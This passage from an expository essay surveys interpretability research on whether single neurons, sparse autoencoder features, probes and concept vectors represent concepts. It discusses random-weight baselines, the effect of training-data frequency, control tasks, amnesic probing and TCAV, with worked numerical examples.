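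They argue that weak activations can be set aside. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If weak activations hardly affect the output, a description that covers only the strong ones loses little. Earlier researchers could not assume this, because nobody had shown that medium activations could be ignored. When Cammarata hand-labelled images for CLIP's neurons, he sometimes found that medium and strong activations responded to different things.

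Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it activates does not mention the name John. But in both cases it pushes the model towards that word.

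Researchers found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model state a fact wrongly, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

This consistency comes partly from the architecture, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector and its contribution can vary only in size and sign. The vector could still combine several concepts, and which of them matters could depend on the context. Shone and Dunlap's figure counts only unrelated concepts contributed at once, so it does not rule out a neuron that contributes different concepts in different contexts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026)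 start from the view that neurons are polysemantic because each activation contributes to several features in a way that depends on context.

The change of question also changes what a label means. The label "John" names a word the neuron promotes, and the neuron promotes it for both a saint and a piece of software. This effect is better evidence of use than a set of top-activating examples, but it is poor evidence that the neuron represents any particular John.

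### How demanding the tests are

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But random text is easy to tell apart from those passages. For the Colorado neuron, a description such as "western American states" would probably do almost as well, because few random passages mention any of those states. Using passages about Utah instead of random text would be a better test.

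How rarely a neuron is strongly active also matters, as it did for the Monarch neuron. If a neuron is strongly active in only one passage in a thousand, most predictions of strong activity in ordinary text would be false alarms, even if 95 per cent of all predictions were right.

Two of their other tests are more demanding. In one, a model used the description to predict a neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with the predictions. This undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. To do this, the predictions must have the right strength at the right tokens, although the test covers only passages where the neuron is highly active. In the other, models used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that text fitting the description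 is enough to activate the neuron, but other kinds of text might activate it as well.

Neurons also need to do better than other directions in the same layer. In BERT, random directions produced recognisable patterns as often as neurons did. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of computational roles, but they report the 95 and 73 per cent in their abstract without a matching figure for random directions. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much of the success is specific to neurons.

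Whether single neurons seem the right place to look in AlexNet depends on what they are compared with. Bau and colleagues found far more concept detectors among individual neurons than among random mixtures of them. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The choice of comparison also matters for learned features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a study in which classifiers built on autoencoder features lost some of their apparent advantage when the researchers added stronger classifiers that used the original activations.

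In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) tested the claim that few activations matter. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
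|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This is consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, which explain only one preference between two verbs. It shows how much of what the model predicts is still unexplained after a researcher has understood a few hundred neurons.

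inneratom-ai also object that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Once they count it, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, compared with the 7.8 per cent that the paper reports for the chosen experts.

They also question selectivity in mixture-of-experts models, where an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. Its neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the input. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. They have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

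### Partial agreement and open objections

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but not about the network as a whole. She believes that a well-trained model working near its capacity compresses its features by superposition in the residual stream, not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs superposition more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which she doubts is worth correcting. She also cites a method from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, that breaks a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

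On this view, a single neuron could be interpretable even if the information it receives is not. Turner and colleagues describe a related problem that would remain even with a perfect set of features. The connections between features would have to pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some pairs would appear strongly connected even though the connection does nothing useful. Such connections could mislead a researcher who traced a cat neuron's role from the weights alone.

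Other researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their comments to MIT Technology Review and elsewhere. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings. They made these comments in October, before the companion paper appeared, but Hilton's would hold even if every neuron had a single function, because a list of those functions would not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

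In Shone and Dunlap's second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, single neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons, so even the best neurons probably missed some of the information about harm in the model's activations. No one has yet independently checked the 90 per cent figure, but inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to do so.

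## When a strong response reflects the data

Even a neuron with one clear label may reveal more about the training data than about the network. Cats were common in YouTube videos in 2012. A sceptic can say that a network trained on those videos was likely to develop a neuron that responds to cats, and that the neuron only reflects what was salient in the data.

Salience can mean three things here. A category may be frequent, as cats are on YouTube. It may be conspicuous, changing the input a great deal, as a bright object on a dark background does. Or it may usually appear with a cue that is easier to detect than the category itself. A network can represent a category that is frequent or conspicuous, but a neuron that responds to an accompanying cue instead of the category itself does not represent it.

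### What one neuron learns from two patterns

An autoencoder with one hidden neuron shows why training without labels favours frequent and conspicuous patterns. It has no function f, so the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To rebuild the input, the network multiplies that activation by a list of output weights and adds a constant to each result.

Suppose that the inputs contain two patterns, A and B, which appear independently of each other and occupy different pixels. A is present in 20 per cent of inputs and B in 2 per cent. A pattern of strength s that is present in a share p of the inputs has a variance of

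s² × p × (1 − p)

| Pattern | Share of inputs | Strength | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.16 |
| B | 2% | 1 | 0.0196 |
| B at triple strength | 2% | 3 | 0.1764 |

One neuron can keep track of only one direction. If it tracks A, the network rebuilds A perfectly, and the best it can do for B is to output B's average every time. The mean squared error is then B's variance, 0.0196. If the neuron tracks B instead, the error is 0.16. A neuron that responds to a mixture, at an angle θ from A towards B, leaves an error of

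0.16 sin²θ + 0.0196 cos²θ

This is smallest when θ is zero, so a neuron that tracks only A has the lowest loss. If B becomes three times as strong, its variance rises ninefold to 0.1764, which is more than A's, and the best neuron tracks B instead, even though B is still ten times rarer than A. The switch happens when B reaches about 2.9 times its original strength.

Frequency helps a pattern only up to a point. A pattern present in 98 per cent of inputs has the same variance as one present in 2 per cent. The network can add the more common pattern to every output as a constant and rarely be wrong.

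The same autoencoder can also learn to respond mainly to an accompanying cue. Suppose the faint pattern that marks a category always appears in the training data with another pattern three times as strong. The best neuron then gives the strong pattern three times the weight of the faint one. It responds at 90 per cent of its usual strength to the strong pattern alone, and at 10 per cent to the faint one alone. On data like the training data, the neuron would detect the category perfectly, and only inputs that contain one pattern without the other could reveal its reliance on the cue.

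Networks with many neurons can store more than one pattern, but they still tend to store the common ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together a few of 3,200 known features at a time. The features were equally strong on average, but the rarest appeared in about 3 examples in a million and the most common in about 6 in 100. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, and each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. Three of the four also recovered almost nothing when every feature was equally frequent, so rarity was not the only obstacle.

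### Why frequency does not rule out representation

None of this counts against the claim that a cat neuron represents cats. The number of cats on YouTube helps explain how the neuron arose, but whether it represents cats depends on what its activation indicates and what the network does with it. Someone who has seen hundreds of cats and no okapis will recognise only the cats, which is no reason to deny that they have a concept of a cat. A network that learns from examples needs enough of them. When Le and colleagues removed faces from the training frames, their best face neuron lost most of its advantage.

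Two other explanations would further weaken the claim that the neuron represents a concept. The response might not depend on learning, in which case it isn't evidence of what the network learned. Researchers can test this by looking for the same response in a network with random weights. The response might also follow a cue other than the category, which they can test with inputs that contain the cue without the category, or the category without the cue.

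Random weights explain very little of the original cat neuron's accuracy, since the best neuron in the untrained network was barely more accurate than answering "no" every time. Other selective neurons have compared less favorably with neurons in untrained networks.

### Face-selective neurons without any training

The best-known example is *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, in which Baek, Song and colleagues filled AlexNet's filters with random numbers. They showed the network greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. About 250 neurons in each network responded selectively to faces, which is more than chance would explain, since at most about 43 would pass the statistical threshold of 0.001 by luck.

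The neurons' response depended on more than eyes or skin texture. When the researchers cut the faces into patches and rearranged them, or kept the texture but destroyed the layout, the response was no greater than to other objects. The response to intact faces carried over to four sets that the researchers had not used to select the neurons. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, an earlier conference abstract from the group (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), reports face-selective neurons in an AlexNet with shuffled weights, this time tested against 15 other classes of object.

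Baek and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect faces from these activations. It did better than chance with a single face-selective neuron, and about as well with 465 of them as with the whole layer. It also did about as well with neurons selective for hands, horns, flowers or chairs, which is less surprising given how few kinds of picture it had to tell apart.

A neuron in a network that has learned nothing can still respond more to faces than to other things, and experimenters can detect faces by applying their own classifier to its activation. The network itself does not use that activation for anything.

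Conspicuous categories have an advantage even here. When the researchers tested ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they found selective neurons for only 39. Categories whose pictures formed a tight cluster in the layer's activations tended to have more selective neurons, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers suggest that faces have this advantage because their layout is simple and easy to distinguish from other things, neither of which depends on how often anyone has seen a face.

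There are two replies to this result. One is that no neurons in untrained networks passed Dipani and Ratan Murty's stricter threshold. The other comes from what Baek and colleagues found when they trained AlexNet on three collections of labelled pictures:

| Training pictures | Selectivity of the face neurons, compared with no training | Face detection, compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with face pictures added | Higher | Better |
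| Ordinary ImageNet, which shows faces but has no face category | Lower | Not stated |
| 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces | Lower | Worse |

After training with added faces, the network had fewer face-selective neurons than at the start, but they were more sharply tuned. The researchers propose that training strengthened the neurons that were already well tuned and eliminated the weak ones. If so, a trained neuron's selectivity can be partly due to chance in its starting weights and partly learned, and a count of selective neurons will miss the learned part. Training on ordinary ImageNet reduced face selectivity even though the pictures contained faces, which counts against the idea that a network automatically reflects whatever is in its data. Nothing in the training task rewarded the network for detecting faces, and a network trained to reconstruct the pictures might have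 behaved differently.

### Neurons that seem to respond to number

A similar dispute concerns the number of objects in a picture. In 2019 Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that a network trained only to classify objects contained neurons that responded to particular numbers of dots. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the analysis. The original test used 16 numbers between 1 and 30, each in three styles: ordinary dots, dots with the same total area and density whatever the number, and mixed shapes that together covered the same overall region. There were seven pictures of each combination, or 336 in all. A neuron counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between styles, and showed no significant interaction between the two.

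By this test, 3,601 of 37,632 neurons (9.6 per cent) were number-selective. When Zhang and Wu gave the same network random weights, 12.8 per cent were. The untrained network's averaged response curves even resembled those of neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, and this kind of resemblance had been part of the original evidence.

They also increased the number of test pictures. About 2 per cent of the neurons in the object-trained network passed with 20 pictures per combination, and none passed with 80. In a network trained to classify pictures by number, 68.4 per cent passed at first, and about 60 per cent still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

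Zhang and Wu conclude that the original finding was an artefact of too few pictures. The random-weights result shows that the neurons needed no training on objects. But chance is a poor explanation for the neurons, because at a threshold of 0.01 it should have produced a significant effect of number in about 1 per cent of neurons, not 9.6 or 12.8 per cent.

The design of the test suggests a different explanation. A neuron passes only if style has no significant effect on its response, and a small sample makes a real effect easier to miss. A neuron whose response rises with the number of dots but also depends slightly on their size may pass with seven pictures per combination, because these are too few to detect the effect of size, and fail with 80. On this reading, the extra pictures showed that the neurons respond to something that accompanies number, such as the total length of the dots'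 edges, but did not rule out that the responses carry information about number.

Further evidence suggests that trained and untrained networks differ in kind. Kim and colleagues reported number-selective neurons in an untrained network in 2021. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirms this and reports that a third of the number-selective neurons in its untrained network responded most to a picture with no dots. The neurons in the untrained network mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, which suggests that their responses simply rise or fall with the amount of material in the picture. In the object-trained network, more of them preferred a number in between, as neurons in animals do, and their responses were less variable.

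Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, asked whether the object-trained network had failed only because it had not been trained on dots. They used pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, for both training and testing, with 16,000 pictures in the test set.

| Trained to classify | Number-selective neurons, out of 37,632 | Performance on number |
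|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 (0.39%) | Poor |
| Number | 19 (0.05%) | Good |
| Both | 71 (0.19%) | Good |

The network trained on number had the fewest number-selective neurons, although it could classify number well and partly generalised to objects it had never seen. Brandes and colleagues suggest that it spread the information over many neurons. The rule against any effect of style is also extremely strict with 16,000 pictures, so it probably excluded some neurons that were useful for judging number. Either way, the selective neurons were a poor indicator of what the network could do. Brandes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger in which number was easier to read from an object-trained network after the experimenters excluded the number-selective neurons.

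### Interpretable features from random language models

Random weights have caused similar trouble for sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, worked with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. The models they used had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of five versions:

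- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with every set of weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token as it enters and leaves the model;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred.

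A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained model, while the control scored near chance.

The control suggests that the scores reflect structure in the text. In a random model, the token "cat" still enters as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights leave it distinguishable from other tokens. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only for "cat", and "the word cat" will accurately describe it. The control removes this structure from the input by giving "cat" a new list of numbers at every occurrence, and the scores collapse even though the model's trained weights are unchanged.

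Heap and colleagues did find that the trained and random models had different kinds of features. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that is active for a single token, and three bits for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to topics or meanings rather than words. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. So a network can have a feature for the word "cat" without learning, but probably not one for cats under many different names, even though a description score rates the two as equally good.

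Other comparisons have favoured trained models more clearly. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model found that scores separated trained from random weights, and a 2024 study of chess networks found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest. They conclude that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models.

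### Random directions in a trained model

For their random baselines, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had fixed random weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, the feature directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

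The version with adjustable directions performed nearly as well as a normal autoencoder. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the normal autoencoder, on how well descriptions predicted when a feature was active. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

"Close to random" overstates how random this version is, however. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8). The activations are lists of 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a turn of 37 degrees leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully fixed versions did worse, explaining 58 and 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a normal autoencoder. When the weights that activate the features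 were fixed, only about 30 per cent of the features had a description score above 0.7.

Even so, one result for fixed random directions applies to any search for a selective neuron. The concept-detection test picks the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, much as Le and colleagues picked the neuron that best separated cats from distractors. At one setting, an autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a normal one, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The best neuron in a large layer therefore needs to beat the best of equally many random directions, not the average one.

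These results come from a trained model, so they do not show that its activations would have been as informative without training. A random direction in a trained layer may reflect much of what the model has learned, even if the model does not use that direction.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

If frequency shapes what training produces, it should also show up in what researchers find inside language models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this with factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They looked for a single formula per relation that would turn the model's activations for a subject, s, into its activations for the answer, o:

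o ≈ Ws + b

Here W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, both estimated from eight examples. To check that the formula captures something the model uses, the researchers edited the activations for one subject and measured how often the model switched to the intended answer, such as predicting that Miles Davis played the guitar. They call this success rate causality.

They then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training text, which was about two trillion tokens for the OLMo models. The correlation between this count and causality was 0.82. Causality averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the model reached that count early or late in training made little difference.

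The link was strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could work backwards from measurements on the formulas to estimate how often an answer such as "The Beatles" appeared in the training text. Their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time. What researchers find in a model therefore does reflect the data. But causality measures an effect on the model's output, so the frequent relations were also the ones with the best evidence that the model represents and uses them.

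Rare relations are harder to interpret. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data. Causality for this relation was only 44 per cent, so the model evidently had the information in a form that a single formula did not capture. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods. If they are just easier to find, a researcher who finds a neuron for cats but none for okapis has only weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of okapis.

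### Structure that the network does not use

A network's activations can also contain patterns that play no part in what it computes. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how the numbers in a layer are distributed, from features of the model, which its computations depend on. The essay argues that methods which study one layer's activations in isolation, including inspecting single neurons, are likely to find features of the activations.

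Its simplest example is a model that computes something from two numbers, x and y. In the data, the pairs always fall on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will still be visible in the model's activations, because they are only transformed copies of the input. A researcher who finds the curve there may think the model has learned it. The random Pythia models are an extreme case, since they make no useful predictions but their activations still preserve the identity of the words.

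As a second example, suppose that a model stores blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and that its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will learn one for each combination, because each object then activates one feature instead of two. The "red square" feature would be selective and accurately described, but the model's computation would not use that category. The layer's activations alone could not reveal the mistake, because another model might store the same four objects and use the combinations.

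Some readers of the essay objected that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. One added that it can be useful to know that a model distinguishes red squares, even if it does so by detecting red and square separately. Those defending the essay replied that if researchers have to examine later computations, then studying a layer in isolation is not enough, as the essay argued. They also doubted that a changed output shows that the model uses that exact feature, since changing a direction close to one the model uses would have a similar effect. They agreed, however, that the essay's argument is not conclusive, which is why its title includes "may be".

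## What probes and concept vectors add

Some information in a network may not show up in any single neuron, as CLIP's ability to recognise San Francisco suggested. A probe, a small classifier trained on a whole layer's activations, can detect such information. But in learning to tell cats from other things, the probe may do some of the computation itself, so its success is harder to credit to the network.

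### How a linear probe works

To probe a layer for cats, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures and label each one "cat" or "not cat".
2. Run the pictures through the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and record the layer's activations for each.
3. Train a classifier on most of the pictures to predict the label from the activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining pictures.

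A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A probe computes a score from the weighted activations of a layer's neurons, and a positive score counts as "cat". The search for a cat neuron is a special case in which every weight except one is zero. The experimenter supplies the category in both cases, but the neuron search uses the labels only to pick one neuron and set a threshold, while a probe uses them to set a weight for every neuron in the layer.

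Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for cats and for cars, and neuron 2 has an activation of 1 for cars only. Neither is a good cat detector, but a probe that subtracts the second activation from the first will detect cats perfectly. A later layer could do the same subtraction, but the probe's success does not show that any layer does.

### Control tasks

The more complex a probe is, the more of the computation it can do itself. A modern image classifier trained on raw pixels can detect cats very well, but nobody would conclude that the pixels represent the concept of a cat.

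Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model trained on unlabelled text, for 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word.

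| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call this gap "selectivity". It is a property of a probe and is unrelated to how selectively a neuron responds. The first two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one can memorise nearly any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

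The larger probe also often mistagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names, an error the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found signs of a name and signs of a plural separately, and combined them itself.

The gap can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe reached 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on a version whose context-processing layers had random weights, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training. The gap was 31.4 points for the trained layer but only 20.6 for the random one, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the random version.

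*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. One probe in its comparison scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

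A large gap, or high selectivity, also doesn't show which property the probe detects. A probe meant to detect cats could have a large gap even if it detects sofas instead. The control only rules out memorising words, and other shortcuts need their own controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property.

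*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build a control for a probe. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when the researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position and trains control probes on those. All 50 real probes in its main analysis did better than their controls.

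### Information the task never required

Even a probe that takes no shortcut may find information that doesn't help the network do its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the judgement. They trained a second set on the same number of ordinary pairs.

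In one type of network, a probe then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.79 per cent accuracy after past-tense training and 82.93 per cent after ordinary training. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Much of the information about tense came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

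They also built a task in which earlier training could not interfere. A network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, although less well in smaller networks, which seem to have had less capacity for irrelevant information.

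An accurate probe for cats is weak evidence that the network needs information about cats. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, but this is true only if the probe could have found the information in the form the network stores it. A linear probe may miss information that a later layer can still extract.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the direction it relied on. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with

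h′ = h − (h · v)v

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
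|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe easily found the ends of phrases, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy when the input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in most of BERT's training, removing the information lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT seems to use phrase ends a little at this stage, and may use them more in earlier layers.

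Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation across six properties between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property harmed the network's performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase results are enough to show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the network uses a property.

The method removes much more than its target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two properties, the original method needed more than 760 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. They compared it with mean projection, which removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others.

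| Word prediction after removal (94.1% before) | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. Mean projection did more damage than removing random directions for all three, which supports the conclusion that BERT uses this information. But the effects were much smaller than Elazar and colleagues had reported. For the broad part of speech, accuracy fell by about 7 points rather than 32. It fell by 4 points with a third method, LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could find.

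Removing random directions is also a weak control for mean projection, because a dozen random directions out of 768 usually carry little of the variation in the activations, while the differences between averages may carry a lot. Removing any directions that carry as much variation might do some harm. Both groups therefore also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final stage. After mean projection, this raised accuracy to about 97 per cent, which suggests that the labels could make up for most of what was missing. However, the original accuracy was only 94 per cent, so the retraining or the extra information must have helped as well.

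### Concept activation vectors

Amnesic probing removes information about a property and measures how much worse the network performs. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) instead measured how a network's output changes when its activations move slightly towards a concept. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), can show whether stripes matter when an image network recognises zebras.

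First, they collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Next, for each zebra picture x, they compute the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the network's output for "zebra". The gradient ∇h lists how fast that output would change as each neuron's activation increased. In a layer of two neurons with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, a small step towards stripes would raise the output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

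Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues train each concept's vector many times, typically 500, each time against different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test led them to discard a high score for "dotted" among zebras in one layer.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds. With 500 runs whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would be significant if the runs were independent. They are not fully independent, because they share the same concept pictures. The score also doesn't reflect the size of S, so a concept that raised the output by a tiny amount for every zebra would get the maximum score of 1.

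The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong for each network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results, both for cabs, where all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and for cucumbers, where their reliance on it varied.

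A vector may still stand for something other than its label. Freiesleben gives the example of a set of basketball pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. The vector might then represent orange, and the score would correctly measure the network's sensitivity to orange, but a researcher would mistake it for sensitivity to basketballs. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not help, because few of them would contain anything orange.

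Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector. The top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEO pictures included suits and ties. One remedy is to choose the comparison pictures deliberately. In many of their experiments, they separated stripes from dots and meshes rather than from random pictures, so that features shared by patterned surfaces could not define the vector. For a basketball vector, the comparison pictures would need to include oranges and traffic cones.

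### Probes limited to a few neurons

Researchers also use probes to find individual neurons that carry information about a concept. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) describes a common method, in which researchers train a probe on all the neurons, rank the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, and retrain on the top few. If accuracy stays high, the information seems to be concentrated in those neurons.

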